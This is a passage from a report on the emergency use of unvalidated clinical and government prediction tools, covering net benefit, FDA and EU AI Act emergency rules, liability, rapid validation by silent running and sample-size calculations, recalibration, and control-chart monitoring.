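A hospital also cannot treat every patient as high risk when that means giving each one a bed. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives a method for calculating how much net benefit remains when resources run out. For example, suppose Michigan had only 20 monitored beds and filled them at random from the 55 flagged patients. About 15 beds would go to patients who later got worse and 5 to others. At a 20% threshold, the net benefit would fall from 0.096 to about 0.035. Singh and colleagues note that a hospital can recover some of the loss by converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients, but false positives then carry a higher penalty.

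When beds are scarce, a hospital should compare the alarm with other ways of ranking patients. If it has 55 beds and will fill them all, each true case it admits means one fewer false positive, so the rule that finds the most true cases has the highest net benefit at any threshold. The alarm finds 41 true cases and a lottery would find about 14, but the hospital needs to know how many NEWS or an experienced nurse would find. Aiken and colleagues made this kind of comparison in Togo when they tested phone data against several other ways of choosing who would receive a fixed number of payments.

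Net benefit assumes that acting on any true case does the same amount of good. But some patients would get worse even in a monitored bed, and only comparing outcomes with and without the alert can show how many patients it helps.

### Conditions that change the answer

The case for emergency use is stronger when the institution can reverse its decision. Chappell cites the economist Alex Tabarrok's point that uncertainty can favour trying something reversible, because one can continue if it goes well and stop if it does not. Rainey and Giubilini, in *Return to Status Quo Ante*, likewise call for restrictive pandemic measures to be reversible. But switching off software may not undo the harm it has caused. A hospital that stops using a discharge score cannot help a patient who has already died after being sent home because of it. Reversibility also has little value if nobody is checking whether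 the tool is causing harm.

The case for an untested tool also depends on who bears its errors. Chappell's argument is most persuasive for volunteers who accept a risk to themselves, whereas a hospital that adopts a score usually imposes the risk on its patients. A tool that is beneficial on average can also leave some patients worse off. The Deterioration Index was less accurate for American Indian and Alaska Native patients in the test by Byrd and colleagues, so a hospital that serves many of them has a weaker case for using it than the average benefit suggests.

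Consent can make it fairer to impose such risks, but it is harder to obtain in an emergency. Solbakk and colleagues note that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids medical experiments without free consent and allows no exception for public emergencies. They also doubt that consent can be properly informed when so little is known. TASTE's doctors accepted spoken consent before the procedure and asked for a signature within 24 hours. *Clinician-researcher's perspectives on clinical research during the COVID19 pandemic*, a survey of physicians, found that respondents were much more comfortable with deferred consent to experimental drugs in a pandemic than in ordinary times. The survey doesn't show that patients would agree. A patient who declines to be scored by a ward alert may still get less attention because the nurse is answering other patients' alerts. A hospital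 should therefore tell everyone on the ward about the alert, and ask an ethics committee whether a trial of it needs individual consent.

Finally, an untested tool is easier to justify when it selects people for extra help than when it selects them for restrictions. If an alert only adds nurse visits and ordinary care continues, a patient it misses is about as well off as before. A person wrongly quarantined by a phone-tracking system is worse off and needs a quick way to appeal. Ranking people for scarce help can also leave some worse off. If a faulty score puts a patient last in the queue for a ventilator, he loses the chance he would have had in a lottery.

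## What do regulators allow in an emergency?

An institution that decides an untested tool is worth the risks may still need legal permission to use it. In an emergency, regulators often accept less evidence or postpone their review. The rules depend on who uses the tool and what they use it for. Medical software falls under medical device law, many other sensitive uses in Europe will fall under the EU's AI Act, and US federal agencies follow instructions from the White House budget office.

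### Emergency authorisation in the United States

The main American route for medical products is emergency use authorisation, which FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* describes. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, Homeland Security or Defense first determines that a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat exists or may arise. An infectious disease counts, but a flood that fills a hospital doesn't by itself. The health secretary then declares that the threat justifies emergency authorisations for a type of product, such as medical devices. After that, the FDA may authorise an unapproved product, or an unapproved use of an approved one, if it passes a legal test.

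In September 2020, the FDA (2020) applied that test to COViage, Dascena's program for predicting which COVID-19 inpatients will need a ventilator or drugs to support their blood pressure. The agency found that COVID-19 can be life-threatening, that it was reasonable to believe COViage "may be effective", that the program's known and potential benefits outweighed its known and potential risks, and that no adequate, approved alternative was available.

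The evidence came from the records of adults with COVID-19 admitted to three hospitals between 1 March and 3 June 2020. The FDA's letter does not report the number of patients, the sensitivity or the AUC. The agency reasoned that identifying high-risk patients early "likely provides better care", but past records could not show whether it does.

The finding about alternatives was less demanding than it sounds. Four months earlier, the FDA had given emergency authorisation to another predictive screening program, from CLEW Medical. That isn't an approval, so the program presumably didn't count as an approved alternative. The letter also makes no comparison with simple point scores such as NEWS.

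Hospitals could use COViage only for inpatients aged 18 or over with a positive COVID-19 test recorded during that stay. The program calculates each patient's risk once, as soon as the record contains the patient's age, gender, heart rate, temperature, breathing rate and two blood pressure readings. Staff can't request a new calculation or change the risk threshold. A patient labeled "Not High Risk" therefore keeps that label for the whole stay, even if he is struggling to breathe by the third day.

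COViage does not use oxygen level as an input. In the São Paulo study, the point score that also lacked it missed most of the sickest patients. COViage may do better because it uses machine learning and was tested on patients who had the disease, but a hospital could not tell from the letter whether it does.

The FDA restricted the program's role because of such limits. Staff had to use it alongside ordinary monitoring and never as the only basis for a decision, and a negative result did not rule out deterioration. Hospitals had to train the staff who used it, give patients and clinicians fact sheets, keep records of use, and report harmful events to Dascena and the FDA. Dascena needed permission to change the product, and its advertising could not suggest that COViage was safe or effective. In exchange, the FDA waived its usual rules on manufacturing quality.

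None of these conditions required anyone to measure how often the predictions came true. Reports of harmful events are a poor substitute, because staff seldom notice what a tool misses.

### How an authorisation ends

An authorisation lasts until the FDA revokes it or the health secretary ends the declaration that permitted it. The FDA can revoke an authorisation within months. FDA's *Historical Information about Device Emergency Use Authorizations* lists a general authorisation for infusion pumps that the agency issued in May 2020 and revoked that September.

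The declaration is separate from the better-known public health emergency, and the device authorisations stayed in force when that emergency expired on 11 May 2023. The health secretary determined on 29 June 2026 that circumstances no longer justified the authorisations, and the declarations for COVID-19 devices will end on 26 December 2026, according to the FDA. By then, COViage will have been authorised for more than six years on evidence from about three months of 2020, unless the FDA revokes its authorisation sooner. Vaccines, treatments and new variants have since changed which patients reach hospital and how ill they are.

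FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* lists three more AI tools. CLEW's program was authorised in May 2020, and Tiger Tech's COVID Plus Monitor, a symptom-screening tool, in March 2021. Anumana's ELEFT, which screens for a weakly pumping heart, has an authorisation dated March 2023. All three were still on the list in March 2026, as was COViage. FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices Under Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)* confirms that authorisations for listed COVID-19 devices will lapse on 26 December. To keep selling a product after that, a company needs ordinary marketing permission.

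### Changing a device without a new review

Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A maker that gives a cleared device a new purpose must normally apply again, unless the FDA has already approved a plan for the change. During the pandemic, the agency said it would not object to certain changes made without a new application.

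The policy most relevant to ward alerts was FDA's *Enforcement Policy for Non-Invasive Remote Monitoring Devices Used to Support Patient Monitoring* (2020). It covered heart monitors, blood oxygen meters, electronic stethoscopes and similar devices, some of which can turn their readings into a new index or alarm. It let makers add claims about monitoring COVID-19 patients, offer hospital devices for home use, or change the software so that staff could monitor patients remotely.

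The change must not create an "undue risk". The FDA considered the risk undue if the device was meant to determine when patients needed immediate treatment, or if clinicians would rely mainly on it for a diagnosis or treatment decision. A maker could therefore adapt a monitor to help a nurse review patients at home, but not to sound an alarm when a patient needed immediate treatment.

The FDA recommended that labels describe the available data on a device's new uses and distinguish them from its cleared uses, but it set no minimum amount of data. For computerised tests of thinking and memory, and for some seizure monitors, it also stopped enforcing requirements for clinical data because makers might struggle to collect any during the pandemic. The FDA examined COViage before hospitals could use it, whereas the enforcement policy let makers judge their own changes first.

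Some software needs no permission because US law does not treat it as a medical device. Software that makes recommendations to clinicians is excluded if it meets four conditions. Among them, it must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for each recommendation so that they need not rely primarily on it. The FDA's examples include software that uses a COVID-19 patient's temperature and heart rate to suggest extra monitoring and shows the guideline behind the suggestion. It is doubtful that Epic's Deterioration Index met the condition about independent review, because its structure was unpublished. It is also not one of the two predictive screening programs on the FDA's emergency list.

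The FDA withdrew many of the pandemic policies in stages. Its *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) covered 15 of them, including those for imaging systems and for software that treats psychiatric disorders. These 15 policies stayed in effect until 7 November 2023, 180 days after the public health emergency expired. Manufacturers were to report harmful events from the start of those 180 days, and corrections and removals from the ninetieth day. To keep distributing a device that needed clearance, they had to apply for it. The plan left out six other policies, including the one on remote monitoring, so the November deadline did not apply to modified patient monitors.

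### The proposal to make exemptions permanent

On 15 January 2021, five days before a change of president, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tried to make some of this flexibility permanent. *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* ended 510(k) review for seven low-risk device types and proposed ending it for 84 others. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, the 84 included AI and software for detecting disease on lung CT scans.

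HHS argued that the reviews were expensive. It cited a survey of device companies in which the average cost of bringing a 510(k) product from concept to clearance was about $31 million, including $24 million for work connected with the FDA. It also treated the pandemic as a natural experiment in which it could compare reports of harm before and after the FDA relaxed its rules. HHS counted the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems, and proposed exemptions for types of device with no reports and for others with no reports of deaths.

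Radiology societies and the FDA's own device staff objected, and on 16 April the new administration withdrew the 84 proposals. The notice, HHS and FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), explains why. People often fail to report device problems, and a low count may only mean that few devices are in use. For 50 types of device, HHS had looked only at deaths, including one type with no reported deaths but 52 reports of injury. The original proposal also matched some product names with the wrong codes, and the reviewers found no evidence that HHS had consulted the FDA before publishing it.

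HHS and FDA also objected that reports of harm are weak evidence of whether a device is effective. This is especially a problem for AI, because if a program misses a tumour on a scan, the radiologist may miss it too, and nobody will know to report it. The natural experiment was also weak because many of the pandemic policies covered changes to devices that the FDA had already cleared. Even if those devices had led to no reports of harm, that would be poor evidence about software that nobody had reviewed.

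### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, places most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer and must follow the provider's instructions. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents, sales material and public statements, including the context and conditions of use. A provider could therefore widen a system's intended purpose with a blog post, but this would not widen the context in which the system has been validated.

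Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients, ranking emergency calls and making decisions about public benefits. A hospital that set up a general chatbot to triage emergency patients would therefore take on a provider's duties, which include managing risks, documenting the system and testing its accuracy. The chatbot's original developer would have to cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Giving an already high-risk system a new purpose that nobody assessed counts as a substantial modification, which also makes the deployer a provider. It is less clear whether one doctor's improvised question to a chatbot would be enough to trigger these duties.

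Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before the system goes into use. Providers carry out this check themselves for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. Article 46 allows a national authority to let a system into use before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission is temporary, and the provider must complete the assessment without undue delay while it lasts. The authority informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

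In an urgent case, such as a specific and imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system before they have permission and request it during or after use. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. That rule gives them a reason not to abuse the exception, but it can't undo an arrest or search that officers have already made because of the output.

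Article 46 is stricter than the American test in one respect, because the authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Showing that the system "may be effective" would not be enough. The article therefore saves time for a provider that has met the requirements but not finished the paperwork, though it is of little help to an agency whose tool has never been tested for the new use.

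Article 46 would not cover two kinds of case described earlier. AI in medical devices follows the emergency rules in device law instead. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it might not cover a missile battery or a security service's phone tracking.

Most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as triage and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws. Until 2 December 2027, a benefits agency that repurposes a score does not need a conformity assessment under the Act, or an exemption from one, though other laws, such as those on data protection,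 still apply.

### AI in US federal agencies

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21, which set rules for their use of AI. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. They were to stop using any system that did not comply.

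An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess that system in its context and conclude in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of it.

In a crisis, an agency could easily argue that a month of testing would impede critical operations, and the officer who judges the argument works for the same agency. Requiring written reasons is still useful. If a rule like Attorney General Barr's on PATTERN scores relied on a high-impact AI system today, a waiver would have to explain why the agency could not first test the score for decisions about home confinement.

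### How the regimes compare

| | Evidence required | Who decides | When permission ends | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA emergency authorisation | The product may be effective, and its benefits outweigh its risks | The FDA | When the FDA revokes it or the declaration ends | A notice with reasons |
| FDA enforcement policy | No minimum amount, but no undue risk | The maker, at first | When the policy ends | The policy, but not each change |
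| Article 46 of the AI Act | The system meets the Act's requirements | A national authority, though police may start first | After a limited period | No public notice required by the article |
| OMB waiver | A written risk assessment | The agency's own AI officer | No fixed date | A summary |

Emergency authorisation leaves the clearest public record, because the law requires the FDA to publish each authorisation, termination and revocation with its reasons, according to FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID-19*. A researcher can look up what the agency allowed COViage to do. Makers did not have to submit the changes they made under the enforcement policies, so there may be no comparable record of those changes.

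The European rule on expiry is the strongest on paper, because only Article 46 requires someone to complete the missing assessment while the system is in use. COViage's authorisation, by contrast, could continue for years without a new test. But nobody has yet seen how the European rule works in an emergency, and an authority might find it hard to switch off a system that emergency services depended on.

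### Who may be liable

Liability for harm is a separate question from permission to use a tool. In the United States, the PREP Act of 2005 lets the health secretary grant immunity from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct, for activities related to the use of certain emergency products. The FDA explains that these include products authorised for emergency use, but the immunity requires a separate declaration. The immunity may also depend on keeping to the permitted use. The FDA wrote that use of COViage "may not exceed" the terms of its letter, so a hospital that ran the program on patients without a positive test might lose its protection.

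The enforcement policies gave less legal protection. HHS and the FDA describe them as non-binding views on how the agency should use its enforcement resources, which leave legal obligations unchanged. If an altered monitor injured a patient, its maker could point out that the FDA had not objected, but that alone would probably not defeat a lawsuit.

Where no immunity applies, liability usually depends on whether each party took reasonable care, even if the off-label use was lawful. A court would probably consider the emergency and what else the hospital could have done at the time. It might be less lenient if the hospital had ignored a written warning or used the tool for several months without checking its results. The developer can argue that the hospital used the tool outside its stated purpose, but this defence is weaker if the developer had publicly encouraged the new use.

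A new EU directive on product liability explicitly covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts will have to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use a product, so a narrow statement of purpose won't always protect the maker. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it into service can be liable as its manufacturer. This could include a hospital that retrains a model for a new disease.

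People harmed by a government's tool may have nobody to sue. US law bars claims arising from the combat activities of the armed forces in wartime, and it protects many policy decisions by federal officials even when the officials were careless. A quick appeal to someone who can overrule the score may help a prisoner or benefit claimant more than a lawsuit would, but such appeals are among the practices that M-25-21 allows an agency to waive.

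## How can a tool be checked in days rather than months?

Hospitals usually take months to test a prediction tool on their own patients. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how a London children's hospital ran its model on 1,052 admissions over six months. Most of that time is spent waiting for patients and their outcomes. A crisis brings more of both, and several hospitals can pool their cases, so a limited test may take only a week or two. Michigan analysed the Deterioration Index on COVID-19 patients from its first 30 days of admissions. It could do so partly because it had already been calculating the index for every inpatient since late 2018, without using it in any clinical protocol.

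Suppose the invented hospital now admits 20 patients a day with a new infection, and 26% of them get worse, as happened at Michigan. The hospital wants to use its ward alert to tell nurses which patient to examine next.

### The new use and the closest past cases

The team first writes down which patients, outcome and decision the tool is for, then the assumptions that must hold for the old evidence to apply. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends examining how the inputs and the outcome come about. For example, a model may predict well on a ward because a worried doctor has already ordered a blood test, but do worse when patients first arrive at the hospital and no doctor has seen them yet.

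Staff can check some assumptions within hours. If the alert needs vital signs every four hours, they can look up the times of the last 50 readings. If intensive care is full, they might count patients who met the criteria for a bed instead of those who got one.

Next, the team runs the alert on the past patients who most resemble the new ones, such as those with flu or viral pneumonia. Their outcomes are already in the records, so this may take only a day or two. The team can also imitate a crowded ward by deleting two of every three vital sign readings from the old records. Success on flu patients doesn't show that the alert will work on a new virus, but failure is a good reason to stop.

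The team must count patients rather than scores. The Deterioration Index produces 96 scores per patient per day, so 20 patients followed for three days yield 5,760 scores but only 20 independent cases. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) warns against treating video frames as independent cases and recommends calculating margins of error from the number of patients or operations.

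### Silent running

In silent running, the hospital connects the tool to live data but hides its output from the people who make decisions. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue that hospitals underuse this test, which can also help them choose thresholds and see how a tool would fit into their work.

A silent trial can also reveal faults that tests on past data miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound scans of children with swollen kidneys to predict which of them will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on past scans. When the team ran it silently on 523 new scans, the AUC fell to 0.50 because the model flagged every kidney.

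The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. The team suspected that these differences had caused the failure, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The original scans were JPEGs, and many of the new ones were PNGs. After the team saved the new scans as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of scans and tested it silently on a third set, where the AUC was 0.91.

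The first silent test lasted about five months, but a hospital could have spotted this fault in a day. If the model had kept its original error rates, it would have flagged fewer than half of the new scans, so a dozen flags in a row would have been a warning.

Approval for silent running can also be simpler. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the British hospitals' governance teams approved the test as a service evaluation because the hidden output could not affect anyone's care. However, if the tool works, nurses miss warnings they could have used each day it runs silently, so the hospital should decide in advance how many cases it needs.

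### How many cases are enough?

If the alert catches a share *s* of *n* true cases, the 95% margin of error for its sensitivity is approximately

1.96 × √[*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*].

At 80% sensitivity, this gives the margins below. The time it takes to collect the cases depends on how many patients get worse, which will be about 5.2 of the hospital's 20 daily admissions.

| True cases | Margin (percentage points) | One hospital | Five such hospitals |
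|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 | 5 days | 1 day |
| 100 | ±8 | 19 days | 4 days |
| 246 | ±5 | 47 days | 9–10 days |

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, generally suggest a margin of 5 points or less. An emergency decision may need less precision. Suppose the hospital will use the alert only if it catches at least 75% of true cases. If the alert catches 10 of the first 25, its sensitivity is probably between 21 and 59%, and the hospital can reject it after less than a week of admissions. If it catches 20 of 25, the range is 64 to 96%, and the hospital needs more cases.

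The formula fails when the alert catches every case, because it then gives a margin of zero. Whittle and colleagues describe a correction that adds two successes and two failures before calculating the interval. If the alert catches 25 of 25 cases, the corrected lower limit is about 83%.

These times cover only admissions, and the team must also wait to see which patients get worse. In Michigan's first analysis, half of the recorded events happened within 1.3 days of admission and three-quarters within 3.5 days, but the slowest took 10 days. Five hospitals could therefore have a first answer after about a week and a fuller one after two. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that is correlated with the one that matters. For example, the team might count patients who need high-flow oxygen within a day instead of waiting to see who dies within a month, as long as it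 doesn't treat the two outcomes as the same.

Even with pooling, the alert could be failing at one hospital without anyone noticing. If each of the five hospitals contributes 20 true cases, the margin of error for any one of them is about 18 percentage points.

Checking the predicted risks themselves takes more data. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, call the rule of at least 100 events and 100 non-events a starting point, because the number needed depends on the model and the patients. For a British model that predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients, they calculate that a new test needs 347 patients, 149 of whom get worse, to estimate the AUC to within about 5 points. Measuring calibration properly takes 949 patients, 408 of whom get worse. In a simulation with 100 events in *External validation of clinical prediction models*,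 the 95% interval was on average 0.09 wide for the AUC and 0.46 wide for the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too modest.

### Biases in early data

Including more patients reduces the margin of error but doesn't remove bias, and data from the first weeks of an outbreak can be biased in several ways.

The first outcomes come from the patients who get worse fastest. Suppose that, of every five patients who get worse, three do so within two days and two in the second week. If the alert catches 90% of the fast cases and 50% of the slow ones, its true sensitivity is 74%. But after one week the team has seen only fast cases, so it measures 90%. The team can avoid this error by fixing a follow-up period, such as two days, and including only patients admitted at least that long ago. It can then report sensitivity for deterioration within two days and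 keep following the same patients for later events.

Dropping unfinished cases also distorts the results. Michigan's first analysis left out 78 patients who were still in hospital and had not got worse. Of the 174 it kept, 61 (35%) had got worse. With the 78 included, the share would be 24% if none of them later got worse and 55% if all of them did. In the later group of 392 hospitalisations, 26% got worse, which suggests that leaving out unfinished cases had made the infection look more dangerous. Leaving them out also tends to make alerts look more reliable. At a threshold of 64.8, the index's positive predictive value was 80% in the first analysis and 58% in the later group of 607 stays.

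A fixed follow-up period solves most of this problem too. Whittle and colleagues describe a statistical method for cases where some patients still lack a full follow-up. It estimates each patient's probability of the outcome from the whole group's follow-up. They suggest applying it separately to groups with similar predicted risks, because it assumes that patients with incomplete follow-up are otherwise like the rest.

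Treatment can make a correct alert look wrong. Suppose that during silent running the alert would have flagged 40 patients, of whom 24 got worse, 10 recovered after urgent treatment and 6 recovered without it. The positive predictive value is 60% if the 10 would have recovered anyway, and 85% if treatment saved them all. The team should report both figures and show results by week, because treatment may improve quickly during an outbreak.

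Selective testing makes measured sensitivity too high, as in the earlier example of scarce swabs. The team can correct this by testing a random sample of the people whom clinicians would not normally test. If tests are too scarce even for that, the team can still bound overall sensitivity between the figures for severe and mild infections (90% and 40% in that example) and show how it changes with the assumed share of mild cases.

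### Comparison with current practice and a simple score

While the alert runs silently, the team records which patients the nurses examined first. It also calculates NEWS2, the British point score, for the same patients. All three methods should select the same number of patients, because a method can catch more true cases simply by flagging more people.

Suppose there are 100 true cases. The alert and NEWS2 both catch 60 of them, the alert alone catches another 20, and NEWS2 alone catches another 8. The alert's sensitivity is therefore 80% and NEWS2's is 68%, but the comparison depends on the 28 patients on whom they disagree. If the two were equally sensitive, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence for the alert, but it doesn't count false alarms, which a comparison of net benefit would include.

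The simple score, NEWS2, needs the same scrutiny. Coughlan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Developing useful early warning and prognostic scores for COVID-19*, point out that it gives two points to any patient on oxygen, so a COVID-19 patient whose oxygen flow has to be raised repeatedly gets no additional points. The score also gives considerable weight to a fast pulse and low blood pressure, which are typical of sepsis but less common in COVID-19. Even so, it predicted deterioration within a day better than 22 new COVID-19 models in the test on 411 patients, so a new tool should have to beat it.

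### Which repairs are quick?

Resetting the threshold is the quickest fix. If nurses can examine 30 of the 200 patients on the wards each shift, the hospital can set the threshold at the score that 15% of patients exceed. Staff can do this on the first day because they don't need to know patients' outcomes, though they still need confirmed cases to learn how many the new threshold misses. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), a study of AI systems for medical consultations, warns that hospitals can't reuse each other's score thresholds without adjusting them on local cases.

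Repairing the predicted risks takes longer. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein, 2026) matches each kind of error to the smallest repair that removes it. The table adds approximate data requirements to this scheme.

| Problem | Repair | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Too many or too few alerts | New threshold | Scores alone, then about 100 true cases to check sensitivity |
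| Risks too high or too low overall | New intercept | About 150 patients to detect an average error of 10 points, 600 for 5 points |
| Risks too extreme or too modest | New intercept and slope | About 500 patients |
| A curved relation between predicted and actual risk | A flexible curve | More than 500 patients |
| Different risks among patients with the same score | New weights or inputs | Often thousands of patients |

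The intercept is a constant that moves every patient's log-odds up or down by the same amount, and the slope stretches or compresses the differences between patients. Adjusting them doesn't help if young and old patients with the same score have different risks, because both groups still get the same prediction. Someone then has to change the model itself. The Kaiser Permanente team used 2,309 local hospitalisations when it added inputs to the Deterioration Index.

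The figures of 150 and 600 patients come from applying a formula by Ebrahim and colleagues to an average predicted risk of 26%. If only prevalence has changed and a hospital knows the new value, it can use the prevalence correction to adjust the intercept without data on individual patients' outcomes. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a tool that predicts antibiotic resistance, offers outside hospitals this option.

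Recalibrating a model on too few patients can make its predictions worse. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested this in simulations where the true risks were known. In one, with a 10% event rate, a model's predictions were wrong by 1.5 percentage points on average. Adjusting the intercept and slope on 100 patients, about ten of whom had the event, increased the error to 3.5 points. With 500 patients, the adjustment helped a lot when the original model was poor, but it made some already accurate models slightly worse. Recalibrating with a flexible curve gave the worst results with either number of patients. On real data, recalibrating on 500 local patients largely corrected for a changed event rate.

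The hospital should check whether a model needs recalibration before attempting it. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models for patients recovering from surgery, describes one model that improved after local adaptation and another that remained fairly stable without it. The hospital also needs permission to recalibrate. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends local recalibration only where it is supported and legally allowed, and under the FDA's authorisation for COViage, hospitals couldn't change even the threshold.

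Any repair needs to be tested on patients whose data weren't used to choose or fit it. When the errors are large, Ebrahim and colleagues recommend splitting the local data at random, choosing and fitting the repair on one half, and testing it on the other. When they did this with intensive care data, the second test revealed errors within groups of patients that the first had missed. In simulations with 1,000 patients, their method chose the right repair about 83% of the time.

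### Subgroups and the decision

The team then repeats the main measures for groups in which the alert might fail, such as older patients or those from a particular ward. Kwong and colleagues found that their repaired kidney model had a sensitivity of at least 95% in every subgroup for which they could calculate it. But the 100% figure for girls was based on only six obstructed scans, and a model with a true sensitivity of 70% would catch all six about one time in eight. A hospital with 100 true cases may have only ten from a minority group, which gives the sensitivity estimate for that group a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Ten cases are enough to detect a gross failure but not to show that the alert works equally well for everyone.

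The hospital should set its requirements before it sees the results, so that nobody lowers them to fit. It can then adopt the alert, reject it, or limit it to a narrower use, such as adding nurse visits without reducing anyone's ordinary care. It should record the software version, threshold, patients, dates, margins of error, missing outcomes, and who made the decision. It should also record what it did not test, so that another ward doesn't mistake the result for general approval.

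### What a quick check cannot show

Rare harms will probably not appear in a short test. If a particular harm affects none of 300 patients, its true rate could still be as high as 1%. At 20 patients a day, a 1% rate would mean 73 people harmed a year.

Silent running also can't show how people will respond to the tool, because they don't see its output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent test can measure accuracy, speed and technical faults but can't directly establish whether the tool saves staff time. Nurses may ignore the alert after a few false alarms, or stop visiting patients the tool hasn't flagged.

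Finally, an accurate alert may not improve anyone's health. Nurses may already know which patients are in danger, or have no effective treatment to offer them. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a step towards randomised trials. The hospital could begin a randomised trial with the ward lottery described earlier.

### When an agency has no recorded outcomes

Agencies outside medicine often lack recorded outcomes, but they can write down the new use, look for missing or outdated inputs, and compare current scores with those from an ordinary month. They can set the threshold so that the tool flags only as many cases as staff have time to review. To estimate accuracy, they need to investigate a random sample of cases, including ones the tool did not flag, and record the outcomes.

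Suppose a benefits agency has 10,000 emergency claims and its software flags 500. Investigators who can't see the scores check 100 flagged claims and 100 unflagged ones. They find 40 false claims in the flagged sample and 2 in the unflagged one. This suggests about 200 false claims among all those flagged and 190 among the other 9,500, so the software catches roughly half of the false claims. But with only two false claims in the unflagged sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 90%, even ignoring the uncertainty about the flagged claims. If investigators checked 1,000 unflagged claims and found 20 false ones, the range would narrow to about 41% to 63%.

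If nobody can establish the truth within days, two experienced caseworkers can judge the sampled cases without seeing the scores or each other's answers. They should also judge cases chosen by a simple rule, such as largest claims first. Their agreement with the software is weaker evidence than an investigated outcome, because people and software can share mistaken assumptions. Agreement may justify using the scores to decide which claims a caseworker reads first, but not to stop anyone's payments.

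## What limits the harm once the tool is in use?

A quick check can miss faults, and conditions can change afterwards, so an institution also needs ways to notice harm, stop it and put it right. Researchers have tested some monitoring methods on past hospital records, and a power cut in San Francisco tested one kind of human backup in real use. Most of the other measures are based on engineering judgement.

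### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

| What staff watch | Faults it can reveal | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as missing or late readings | A broken data feed, or vital signs taken too rarely | Minutes to a day |
| Outputs, such as the number of alerts | A change in the patients, the records or the software | A day for a large change, weeks for a small one |
| Outcomes, such as who got worse | Missed cases and false alarms | Days to weeks |

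Outcomes are the best evidence of harm, but they take the longest to arrive. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* notes that tracking a model's performance is hard in practice because someone has to keep labelling new cases.

Outcome checks can also go out of date. Suppose a triage tool is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. Each month a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women, which matches its patient mix, and finds an error rate of about 9%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the true rate rises to about 19%, but a check on the old mix still gives about 9%. Monitoring the tool's inputs would show the hospital that its patients have changed and that it needs a new sample.

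### A control chart for alerts

A control chart compares each day's count with the range that chance alone would usually produce. If a hospital has *n* patients and a share *p* normally trigger an alert, the usual limits are

*np* ± 3√[*np*(1 − *p*)].

With 400 inpatients and an alert rate of 9%, the hospital expects 36 alerts a day, and the limits are about 19 and 53. If the rate rises to 15%, the average day has 60 alerts, and the count exceeds the upper limit on about four days in five. A rise to 11% is much harder to spot, because the average day has 44 alerts and the count exceeds the limit on only about one day in 15. The lower limit matters too, because a sudden drop in alerts may mean that the tool has stopped receiving data.

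The chart's limits must be recalculated when the number of patients changes. If the hospital cancels operations and falls to 260 inpatients, a 15% alert rate gives only 39 alerts, well below the original upper limit of 53. The correct upper limit for 260 patients is 37, so a chart that uses it would still signal a change.

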